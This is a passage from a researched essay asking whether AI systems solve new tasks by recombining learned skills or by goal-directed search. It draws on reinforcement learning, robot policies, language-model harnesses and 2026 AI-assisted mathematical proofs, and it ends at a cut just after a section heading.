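where *ψ*ᵢ is the list of expected totals and *w* is the list of weights. A new goal changes only *w*, so the agent can re-score all its policies with a few multiplications. It then takes the action that has the highest score under any of them. Barreto and colleagues call this rule generalised policy improvement.

For example, suppose an agent has learned one policy for seeking coffee and another for seeking food. Its new task is to get coffee while avoiding food, so the weights are 1 for coffee and −1 for food. It can move left or up, and the table shows its stored totals, with invented numbers.

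| Action now | Policy afterwards | Expected coffee | Expected food | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Seek coffee | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Up | Seek coffee | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Left | Seek food | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| Up | Seek food | 2 | 5 | −3 |

Both old policies would go left, one because that leads to the most coffee and the other because it leads to the most food. But the agent goes up, because that move has the highest new score, 3. It compares the scores again at the next square, without planning a route in advance.

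Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, tested an agent on this task in a small grid. Using just the two policies, it immediately did well at collecting coffee while avoiding food, although it had never trained to avoid anything. An ordinary agent trained from scratch started badly but eventually did better than the first agent. In the 2016 paper, a simulated robot arm that trained on reaching 4 targets also improved at reaching 8 others. The researchers had chosen features that included the distance to all 12 targets, which helped.

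If the stored scores are exact, the new policy is at least as good as every old one in every situation. It can also be better, because the agent may switch between policies along the way. In the 2020 article's example, a commuter agent follows one known route from home to café A, then switches to another known route to café B and the office, although none of its routes covers the whole trip. But if no stored policy went from café A to café B, the agent would never find the trip.

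Barreto and colleagues also prove that the new policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

2 / (1 − *γ*) × (*φ*ₘₐₓ × *d* + *ε*),

where *d* is the distance between the new weights and the closest weights for which the agent has already learned the best policy, *φ*ₘₐₓ is the largest size of the features in one step, *ε* is the largest error in the scores, and *γ* is how much the next step's reward counts compared with this one's. If *γ* is 0.95, the first factor is 40, so even an error of 0.1 in the scores allows a loss of 4. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the scores are accurate and the agent has already learned a fairly similar goal.

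### Is this search?

This method is on the boundary between recombination and goal-directed search. The agent compares actions by their predicted consequences and accepts any goal that can be written as a list of weights, which is much of what Wentworth wanted from general-purpose search. It would also pass the outcome devaluation test, because setting the weight on food pellets to zero would immediately lower the score for pressing the lever.

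However, the agent learned its predictions in advance, and each one assumes that the agent will keep following a fixed policy. It doesn't work out what state an action leads to and then consider what to do there. If someone blocks a corridor, the stored totals still describe the old maze, whereas a planner with an updated map can find a way round. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) reports that a standard version of the method could not adjust to changes in how a grid world worked. The paper's own version did much better because it also received a description of those changes.

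Researchers describe the method in different ways. The 2016 paper says that it corresponds "in some sense" to planning, while the 2020 article calls successor features a middle ground between having a model of the world and having none. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) reserves "planning" for creating new behaviour by reasoning about how one state leads to another, and says that a search over stored policies only selects among existing behaviours. The commuter agent doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it selects a stored policy at every decision but the whole trip is new.

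People seem to reuse policies in a similar way. Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025), in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, had 38 people choose between four cities, each with a different mix of gems, as the price of each gem changed. Two of the cities were always best during training, but the other two were best in the test. People still chose one of the first two on 69% of test trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they did, they picked the better of the two 93% of the time, so they were re-scoring old solutions and not just repeating a habit. But they lost few points by doing this. By the study's payoffs, the better of the first two cities earned an average of 165 points per trial, compared with 180 for the best city overall. People might search more widely if reuse lost them more points.

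### A trained layer that combines skills

These agents combine policies with a fixed formula, so they learn only the policies and their expected totals. Agents can also learn how to combine policies. In *Learning to Compose Skills*, Sahni, Tejani and colleagues (2017) trained separate networks to collect or evade objects of three colours, then froze them. They added a layer that learned to merge the internal activity of two skill networks for a combined task, such as collecting one object while evading another.

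After training on five tasks of this kind, the layer had some success on a sixth pairing and quickly became nearly perfect with practice. On a harder task that combined three skills, it succeeded only about half the time before practice. The layer could carry out "collect this while evading that" with several skills, but the researchers still specified which skills to use and what kind of combination the task needed.

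### Robots that follow the picture instead of the words

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs a robot's movements. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations for a particular robot. They can't demonstrate every task, so the model has to combine skills from different demonstrations.

Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, found that current models often can't recombine learned skills. They tested four publicly released models on both demonstrated and new pairings of objects and places. For example, the models had seen demonstrations of putting a wine bottle on a rack and a bowl on a stove, but not of putting the bottle on the stove. Each model's average success rate was between 89% and 97% on six demonstrated pairings, but between 2% and 51% on five new ones.

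Physical Intelligence's π0.5 performed best of the four. In 38% of its runs on new pairings of object and place, it instead completed a demonstrated task with the same object but a different place. For example, when told to put the wine bottle on the stove, it put the bottle on the rack in one run. When given no instruction, it turned on the stove in one run and put the bowl on the plate in another.

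Yang and colleagues attribute much of this to a shortcut. The scene in a demonstration often reveals which task is under way, so a model can learn the right movements while making little use of the instruction's wording. *APT* (2026) describes a similar finding from other benchmark studies, that most of these models treat an instruction as a label for a known task rather than as a description. This resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of someone who memorises a phrase book and so learns whole sentences without learning how their parts combine.

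### Borrowing actions from another demonstration

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues introduced a training method called CRAFT to block this shortcut. It takes an image from a demonstration and changes the instruction to ask for a pairing that nobody demonstrated. No recording shows how the robot should move for that pairing, but another demonstration shows the skill the robot needs next.

CRAFT splits the information used to choose each movement into two parts. The skill part represents the skill needed now, based on the image and the instruction, and the state part represents the scene, based only on the image. Suppose a demonstration shows the robot about to pick up a blue cube, and the instruction is changed to ask for the red one. CRAFT combines the skill part from this altered example with the state part from another demonstration, in which the robot picks up a red cube. It then trains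 the skill part to produce the movements in that second demonstration. If the change affects only a later step, such as which plate to use, the robot's current movement should stay the same, so CRAFT trains on the movements in the original demonstration.

The researchers tested CRAFT on simulated two-step tasks, which involved picking up a cube and placing it on a plate, and three-step tasks, which added pressing a button at the end. The table shows success rates on new colour combinations after ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model and after CRAFT.

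| Model | Two steps, ordinary | Two steps, CRAFT | Three steps, ordinary | Three steps, CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8.4% | 84.2% | 0.7% | 62.6% |
| π0 | 2.8% | 64.3% | 0.3% | 40.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.1% | 72.1% | 1.1% | 31.9% |

With CRAFT, π0.5 succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts at new combinations on a real robot, compared with 9 of 60 without it. It succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at familiar combinations with or without CRAFT.

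The test was unusually hard for the ordinary models because every demonstration put a cube on the plate of the same colour, so a robot that simply matched colours would have been right every time in training. This is the extreme case of the lack of variety that caused trouble for small networks, since each cube had appeared with only one plate. CRAFT had no demonstrations of the missing combinations, but it trains on instructions for them, so the test instructions were not entirely new to the model. The method assumes that the steps always come in the same order and that the demonstrations include every skill.

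Another comparison suggests that knowing the order of the steps is not the main difficulty. The researchers trained the models on each skill separately, then ran the required skills one after another. With π0.5, this succeeded on only 25.7% of new two-step combinations and 5.8% of three-step ones. One possible reason, based on He and colleagues' analysis of coverage, is that each skill has to start from wherever the previous one left the robot.

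### More varied training and a human coach

The drop on new combinations is smaller when training is more varied. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which every scene allows several familiar tasks, so a robot can't tell from the image alone what to do. After training on 70 single-arm tasks, π0.5 succeeded on 62.8% of familiar tasks and 46.7% of new combinations. With two arms and 57 training tasks, the rates were 68.7% and 37.5%. Some of the new combinations also had more steps than the training tasks, so novelty may not explain the whole drop.

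When π0.5 completed any of the possible single-arm tasks in a new combination, it completed the right one about 82% of the time. In most of its failures, it completed no task at all rather than doing a familiar task instead.

Wilcox and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose language model, through a harness that let it move the robot's grippers. Without training on the benchmark, it succeeded on 34.7% of the new two-arm combinations, close to π0.5's 37.5%. It did well at picking up and putting down objects, but badly at passing them between grippers and moving hinged or sliding parts.

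*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Physical Intelligence model that shows the strongest signs of recombination in a robot. The model folded a T-shirt using a type of robot for which it had no laundry training data, and did as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with that robot. It could also load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not trained on, when a person talked it through the steps.

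In the air fryer task, the coach decided how to combine the skills, and the robot model only had to carry out each instruction in a new setting. The researchers can then train a second model on the coach's instructions to replace the coach, so that the robot works alone. But by then the system has learned the order of the steps from a person.

π0.7 can also receive an image of how the scene should look after the next step. A separate model generates this image, starting from the current camera view and the instruction. The system therefore predicts a desirable future state, which goes beyond a heuristic. But the image shows the robot what to aim for, and the system doesn't need to compare several possible futures to produce it.

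### Keeping every model call familiar

The harness around a language model can also help it combine skills. In a common design, the model receives the full history of the task before every step. As the history grows, the prompt may become unlike anything in the model's training, even if the next step is easy. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) argue in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that a suitable harness can divide an unfamiliar task into model calls that are each familiar, or "locally in-distribution".

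Their main example is the Recursive Language Model (RLM), a harness that keeps a long text outside the prompt, where a program can read it. The main model, called the root, writes code to split the text, send the pieces to new calls to a language model, and process the answers.

Suppose the task is to count how many of 1,000 questions are about a place. The root might write a loop that sends 20 questions at a time for labelling and then counts the labels. With 8,000 questions, the loop runs 400 times instead of 50, but the program stays the same and no call gets longer. Labelling errors still make the count less accurate, but they don't compound from one call to the next.

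### Training on short tasks and testing on long ones

Zhang and colleagues used RL to train the open model Qwen3-30B on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, the training texts had up to 64,000 tokens and two items to find, while the test texts had 2 to 4 million tokens and eight items. With the RLM, they trained only the root's steps and relied on the model's existing ability to answer smaller questions.

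As the RLM improved on the short tasks, it improved by a similar amount on the long ones. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short tasks but carried over much less of what it learned.

The researchers also compared the RLM with two other harnesses that keep the text outside the prompt. The first let the model write code, but that code could not call further models. It worked well when code alone could solve the task, as in following links through a large graph, but not when the system had to read and judge many passages. The second, a coding harness called Pi, could pass work to further models but not from inside a program. With Pi, the model learned habits that failed on longer texts, such as reading a fixed portion of the text or writing out long lists itself instead of using code.

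The RLM also applied what it learned to new subjects when the tasks had a similar structure. Training it to answer questions about categories of short questions helped it answer questions about spam, and training it to find texts with a similar writing style helped it find similar maths problems. The RLM did better than the other harnesses in all three tests of such transfer.

These results fit the researchers' explanation. On most test tasks, the root's steps closely resembled those of some successful attempt in training. In the one task where the researchers could check the smaller answers, they were about as accurate in the test as in training. So the knowledge of how to combine skills was mostly in the root model, as a habit of writing certain kinds of program. The harness's designers also contributed by letting programs call a model. These experiments don't address whether the root plans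 when it chooses a program.

### Where the approach fails

The root has to be able to divide the task suitably. When Zhang and colleagues tested their trained models on eight harder benchmarks that didn't share the structure of the training tasks, the benefits were smaller. Training raised Qwen3-30B's average score with the RLM from 15.3 to 22.3, no better than the 22.6 it got with no harness or extra training. The score of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, rose only from 46.1 to 48.5. The weaker model had also learned to delegate less work to other calls, so RL had not reliably taught it to divide up tasks.

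The researchers got better results by supplying the missing knowledge. For each benchmark, they had Claude Opus 5.5 study separate sample problems, work out a program to solve them, and create practice tasks with different content that the same program would solve. In some of these tasks, prepared answers replaced the smaller model calls, so the root could practise dividing up the work without the cost of running those calls. After fine-tuning on about 9,500 examples, Qwen3.8-27B's average score rose from 46.1 to 58.5, and it needed about a third as many steps. This is an efficient way to teach a method, but it relied on a stronger model to find the method first.

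A model that has learned several methods may still fail to use them in sequence. Zhang and colleagues chose 87 tasks that the fine-tuned model solved 97.5% of the time and linked them in groups of four, so that solving one task revealed the next. If linking them added no difficulty, the model should have completed about 90% of the groups. It completed 55.2%, because it tried to do all four tasks within one growing history. Choosing tasks the model had done well on probably made the 97.5% figure a little too high, but that can't explain such a large gap.

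The RLM can avoid the long history by solving one task and then starting a fresh copy of the harness for the rest. A hint to do this lowered the success rate to 47.2%, but training on examples of it raised the rate to 77.5%. The same training lowered the success rate of the original Qwen3.8-27B, which had not learned to solve the separate tasks reliably, from 19.3% to 9.9%. As in Yuan and colleagues' Countdown experiment, practice at combining skills helped only a model that already had the basic ones.

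## What AI-produced mathematics shows

In most of these experiments, the researchers already knew how to do the tasks they set. During 2026, AI systems also solved mathematical problems that people had tried and failed to solve, some for decades. The models can't have memorised the solutions, because nobody had found them, and other people can check the proofs. Many of the proofs are in Lean, a programming language in which a small program checks every step against fixed logical rules. Mathematics is therefore the strongest test yet of what recombination can achieve. But a correct proof doesn't show how the model found it. What the proof shows about recombination also depends on which techniques mathematicians already knew, what was new in how the proof combined them, and how much of the combination came from the model.

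### Unit distances

In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that among *n* points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. Four points, for example, can have at most five such pairs, which happens when they form two equilateral triangles with a shared side. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample, a way of arranging points that gives more pairs than the conjecture allows.

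The model used tools from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, nobody had successfully applied ideas from this field to the problem before. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, so they had little reason to spend years looking for a counterexample. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

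Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Gowers later observed that the model had relied on "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", though he still thought no human should get credit for the solution. This is recombination, since the model applied existing tools to a problem on which they had not been used before.

Once mathematicians knew about the connection, they substantially improved the result within weeks, and four of them used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products. Much of the difficulty was probably in seeing that the tools applied. But using them was hard too, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman called the construction "intimidating".

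### Erdős problem 1196

Hobbyists using public chatbots have solved other Erdős problems. Liam Price, who dropped out of college, asks a chatbot for a solution, has a fresh copy of the chatbot check the answer, and repeats this until an answer looks workable. He and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, co-wrote a May 2026 paper with others that resolved Erdős problem 1196. The problem concerns the possible size of primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}.

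Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets, so he probably didn't supply the key ideas. His coauthors on the paper include the experts Terence Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman, so the published argument isn't the chatbot's work alone. Price's method is a simple search in which a person runs the loop and the model both proposes and criticises candidate proofs.

Such searches usually fail. In May, a Google DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. People hear mostly about the successes, which makes the models look more reliable than they are.

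A problem listed as open may also have an old, forgotten solution. In January, another team led by Google DeepMind used AI to go through 700 conjectures marked as open. The team solved four and found existing solutions to nine more. Barreto and Price first appeared to succeed on problem 333, but Erdős had already resolved it in a 1977 paper. A model might have learned such a solution in training, so an answer is good evidence of a new combination only if someone has searched the literature thoroughly and found no earlier solution.

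### Zeros of the zeta function

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the inputs for which its output is zero, carry detailed information about how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on a single vertical line when plotted as points on a plane. Before August 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros do. Anthropic then announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proven minimum to 67.2%.

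The proof drew on three earlier lines of work. In 1973, Montgomery introduced techniques for studying how the zeros are spread along the line, but he assumed that Riemann's conjecture was true. More recent papers by Aryan and by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh showed how to use those techniques without the assumption. The third was a 2000 paper by Bombieri.

Claude's new step was to put all the zeros into one expression, in which zeros on the line correspond to positive values and zeros off the line to negative ones. An inequality then shows that a large share of the values must be positive. In the simplest inequality of this kind, if a list of numbers has a positive total, the number of positive entries is at least the square of the total divided by the sum of the squares. For example, if the numbers add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least 100/20 = 5 of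 them are positive. The inequality is elementary. Anthropic says that "the courage to treat the entire space" at once, with the positive and negative parts together, made the difference.

Claude found the new bound while working on the Riemann hypothesis itself, which Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each worked on part of the task. They ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's arguments. After finding the bound, Claude had subagents look for counterexamples, prove the result again from scratch, and download 54 papers to check whether anyone had found it before.

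Sumner's later messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". This seems to have mattered, because Claude was at first sceptical that it could make progress. GPT-5.2 similarly made little progress when Barreto and Price told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make problems sound easier than they were. A model can therefore fail on an open problem because it gives up, even if it has the skills to solve it.

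### Fluid equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. A famous problem, with a million-dollar prize, is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity such as its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The Euler equations are a simpler version without internal friction.

In September 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, with substantial help from AI, proved blow-up for several fluid equations, including Euler's, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) explains that they extended an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The approach starts with a simple flow and adds a small, fine ripple in one place. The larger flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and the construction then repeats with a finer one. In earlier work with this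 approach, the outside force could not be fully smooth.

Hours after Buckmaster described this work, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that blow-up can happen in both sets of equations without any outside force. For Navier–Stokes, they used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao calls this approach one of the expected ways to reach the result (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

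The overall strategy was therefore familiar to specialists, and the achievement was making it work. That can still take a great deal of invention, but the unit distance result is stronger evidence that a model can find a surprising connection by itself.

The written version of an AI proof can also be a poor guide to its ideas. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof doesn't correspond to the Lean proof released with it. Readers may therefore have been studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

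### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with a generalised version about primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code. Alpöge did not publish a written version, because a draft had run to more than 250,000 pages. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that several independently written checkers accepted the proof within two days.

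In his announcement, Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. In simplified form, the method puts an upper limit on the number of points on a curve by constructing a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated *m* times at each of *N* points, then *N* × *m* can't exceed *d*, so *N* is at most *d*/*m*. For a given *d*, this limit gets tighter as *m* increases. With a degree of 1,000 and zeros repeated 10 times, for example, there are at most 100 points.

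Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge compares finding one to differentiating whole numbers. The new proof imitates repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift acts as one more repetition. For a sum over primes up to *X*, the chain has about √*X* lifts, or about a thousand for primes up to a million.

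*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into three stages. The first, by far the hardest, uses the chains of lifts and other number theory to put an upper limit on certain sums over primes. The second uses standard analysis to show that a zero to the right of Riemann's line would eventually break that limit. The third uses the zeta function's symmetry to rule out zeros to the left.

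Alpöge supplied much of the direction. He had recognised Stepanov's method, without the repeated zeros, in an earlier result from OpenAI. He then combined two ideas in a simplified setting and steered Claude toward a similar situation for the real problem. He says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Maier credits Claude with the idea of the chain, but Alpöge writes that the simplified setting "led us" to the chain and credits Claude specifically with its length. He also says that Claude made many other contributions that left him in awe.

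Quanta Magazine judges that the Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required its human guide's expertise. It took months of guided work, whereas OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, most of which came from a single prompt, as Torres notes. Torres counts 377 results in that release, while Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, counts 706. The Riemann proof is the most impressive of these results, but it is weaker evidence than the unit distance counterexample on whether a model can choose the right combination without an expert.

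### Known techniques and new ideas

Mathematicians can't yet say how original the Riemann proof is. Tao's first impression is that it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and symmetrical functions. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But experts told Quanta Magazine that they couldn't understand Alpöge's outline. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leader in computer-checked mathematics, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

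The evidence should become clearer. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide written with several AI models, includes a list of the published results that the proof uses. The guide still leaves thirteen necessary statements unproved and relies on the Lean code for them.

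So far, most of the AI results that people understand apply known techniques in new places. However, James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, said in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the August result on zeta zeros seemed to provide "a new real idea", which the problem had needed. Andrew Sutherland of MIT called the result further evidence that AI can do interesting research as well as solve specific problems that people give it.

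Maynard's view is compatible with Anthropic's description of the proof as a combination of earlier work. The methods it combined had already been published, but the step that joined them had not, and specialists who knew the papers hadn't taken it. Whether that step counts as a new idea or a new combination depends partly on how finely one divides the skills involved. Recombining published methods can evidently produce what an expert in the field regards as a real idea.

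In a March interview quoted by Williams, Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. On Alpöge's account, the proof looks more like a new connection, since Stepanov's method and theta lifts both already existed. This assessment could change as people study the proof. None of the results clearly required a concept that couldn't be built from existing ones. Such a concept would be stronger evidence against the view that AI only recombines, though human mathematicians rarely produce one either.

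In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) compares the proof to Move 37, a startling move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The comparison conveys how surprised people were, but it doesn't favour either explanation of how Claude works, because AlphaGo combined learned patterns with a tree search. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must give people insight. Their objection concerns what mathematics is for and doesn't diminish the result as an achievement in problem-solving.

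### Searching for proofs and acting in the world

These results show how much a system can achieve by recombining known techniques and searching for a proof, which is much easier than searching over states of the world. They don't show that recombination works without search, since Claude tried hundreds of ideas and discarded the failures, and Price did much the same by hand.

Applying a rule of logic to a statement has a definite result, so a system doesn't have to estimate how likely each outcome is or guess how other people will respond. It can also abandon a line of argument and go back to where it started, whereas a cook who ruins her only fish can't start the dish again. Claude's 650 failed ideas used up only computing time.

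The freedom to make many attempts is especially valuable when the results can be checked reliably. Suppose each attempt at a proof has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. A system that can recognise a correct proof has about a 95% chance of finding one within 3,000 attempts, whereas someone with the same odds of winning a court case may get only one attempt.

Checking also stops errors from accumulating. Anthropic reports that in another project, Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem containing 29,511 smaller theorems. The proof follows the known argument by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor, so its length reflects careful execution rather than a new strategy. Without checking, if each theorem independently had a 99.99% chance of being right, the whole proof would have had only about a 5% chance of containing no mistakes. Lean rejects an invalid step immediately, so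 Claude can try again before building on it.

However, running a long research project takes some planning. Claude had to divide work among its subagents, decide which leads to pursue, and notice that a failed attempt at one problem had produced progress on another. People who think hard problems require general goal-directed reasoning can reasonably cite this as evidence. But the project took place entirely on computers, and Claude could repeat almost any step that went wrong. Its planning may not carry over to settings where mistakes have serious consequences and other people have their own plans.

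After Alpöge's announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". In 2021, he had thought that shallow patterns and a narrow search might be enough to prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach. The two remarks are compatible if he thinks the Riemann proof is too broad to be found that way. But an expert guided the model, which also had access to a reliable checker, so it is hard to know how much general reasoning the model contributed. Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for such a proof doesn't extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding, and that the same models would struggle to plan a wedding. Weaker feedback could be one reason, since the flaws in a wedding plan may not show until the day itself, while a failed proof eventually runs into a gap or a counterexample.

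## Whether choosing the right combination is itself goal-directed search

The mathematical results give a reason to doubt that recombination can replace goal-directed reasoning. The techniques behind the new bound on zeta zeros were in published papers, yet specialists who knew those papers had not combined the techniques. Perhaps acquiring skills is easier than finding a combination that works, and finding one is a search toward a goal. If so, a success credited to recombination still depends on goal-directed search.

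Something has to narrow the choice of skills, which seems to favour this objection, but it doesn't have to narrow the choice to one chain. A library of 100 skills allows ten billion chains of five, and trying them all at one per second would take about 317 years. A sixth step would multiply that by 100. Even if a million of the five-step chains solved the problem, a random choice would work only once in 10,000 tries on average. But if the situation makes only three skills plausible at each step, 243 chains remain, and trying them all takes about four minutes.

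Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, showed how much a network's performance on new combinations can depend on the arrangement of its modules. Their networks answered yes-or-no questions about pictures of scattered letters and digits, such as whether an A is to the left of a B. Each network had three modules, one for each object and one for the relation. In the tree arrangement, the two object modules examined the picture separately and the relation module combined their results. In the chain arrangement, each module worked on the output of the one before. In the hardest version of the training data, each object named first in a question was paired with only one object named second. After this training, the tree was almost perfect on all the other pairs, while the chain did barely better than guessing.

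Training often failed to find the tree by itself. When a network could use either arrangement and began with a 90% probability of using the tree, it got fewer than 0.5% of new questions wrong. When it began at 10%, it got 32% or 48% wrong, depending on the type of module, and ended up using the tree even less. This is probably because the chain could also fit the training questions, so nothing in training favoured the tree. The researchers regard 10% as a very lucky start, since harder tasks allow vastly more arrangements. Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues likewise found that good arrangements appeared only when they added a pressure toward structure (*Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, 2021).

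These experiments support the claim that the arrangement can be harder to find than the parts. But once training had selected the tree, the network used it for every question without searching again.

### Four ways of narrowing the choice

A system can narrow the choice in at least four ways, which differ in how much they depend on predicting what will happen.

| Way of choosing | Does it model the world? | What does it optimise? | Can it take a new goal? | How does it fail in unfamiliar situations? |
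|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned routing | Not necessarily | Agreement with choices that were right in training | Yes, if the request resembles those in training | It picks a familiar arrangement that doesn't fit |
| Generate-and-test | Only if the checker has to predict consequences | The checker's verdict | Yes, with a suitable checker | It runs out of attempts, or finds a flaw in the checker |
| Decomposition by people or a harness | People do most of this | Success on each piece | Yes, if someone can divide up the task | The pieces don't fit the task, or the model can't do them |
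| Means-ends reasoning in a chain of thought | Yes, in words | Progress toward the stated end | Yes, if words can describe it | It loses track, or has false beliefs about what actions do |

Learned routing maps features of a problem directly to an arrangement of skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model learned a simple form of this during RL, matching forward or backward reasoning to the wording of a problem. In *Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, SkillComposer, to choose from 196 skills, each a package of written instructions that may include code. When the task is to find which Michigan river stations flooded during a particular week, for example, SkillComposer picks three skills, which fetch the official flood levels, download the river data and compare the two. There are more than 7 million ways to pick three skills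 in order. SkillComposer compares a few of them by how well they fit the request, without predicting what would happen if an agent used them.

With these choices, the coding agent GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in 45.3% of runs on a set of practical tasks, compared with 22.2% with no skills and 29.3% with the whole library in its prompt, so narrowing the choice helped. However, an off-the-shelf method that supplied the three skills whose descriptions best matched the task reached 44.0%, a difference of about three runs in 225. Even with skills that people had chosen for each task, the agent failed almost half the time, so choosing skills was not the only difficulty.

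SkillComposer, which was trained on artificial tasks, also did worse on less familiar requests. It chose exactly the right set of skills for 41% of new artificial tasks but only 20% of human-written ones. It also fixes its sequence of skills in advance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) recommends treating selection as a policy that can respond to what has happened so far, rather than as a final ranking of candidates.

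Generate-and-test is a search, but it may search over programs or proofs instead of states of the world. In *GenePlan* (2026), a language model writes programs that solve planning puzzles, and an evolutionary process improves them. The resulting plans scored 0.91 on average, where 1 means that a plan is at least as good as the reference solution. A conventional planner with a 30-minute limit scored 0.93. Replacing the meaningful names in the puzzles made the language model perform much worse, which suggests that its proposals depended on familiar cues.

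The number of attempts depends heavily on the checker. Suppose a task takes five steps with 100 options each. If the checker judges only complete chains, a system may have to try billions. If it can confirm each step as the system goes, the system needs at most 500 tries. Lean falls in between, because it can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads toward the theorem. Claude's 650 failed ideas give some sense of how many dead ends a hard problem can have.

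When people or a harness divide up the task, much of the search happens outside the model, as it did with the robot's coach in the air fryer task. The model may still fail on individual parts. *STaD* (2026) describes a way to find the smallest set of reasoning steps a model must be given before it can solve a problem. On hard mathematics problems, the models most often needed help translating the words into mathematics. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports that a good strategy helps only if the model can carry it out. Choosing strategies with this in mind raised the scores of GPT-4.1 and o3-mini by about 4 to 13 percentage points on a 2025 mathematics contest.

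Explicit means-ends reasoning is the closest of the four to what the objection describes. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested whether models could still plan when meaningless names replaced the usual words for objects and actions. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with ordinary names and none with meaningless ones. Across four types of puzzle that it did not recognise in disguise, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only seven fewer tasks in total than it did with ordinary names. It also wrote much more reasoning on the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. One would expect this if it worked out the effects of actions without familiar cues. But the prompt stated all the rules, so the model didn't have to discover them, as it often would outside a puzzle.

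Writing a solution in order can also force a model to commit too early, as in the Countdown puzzles. Park and colleagues call this the "lookahead bottleneck" and found that smaller models had more trouble with it.

Many systems use several of these methods together, so how much they search is a matter of degree. Picking one chain out of ten billion takes about 33 halvings of the list. If learned cues reduce the list to 243 chains, that accounts for about 25 halvings, and testing has to do only the last eight. The objection is right that all 33 must be done somehow, but the better a system's learned cues are, the less it has to search when it meets a problem.

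### Danger in the plans themselves

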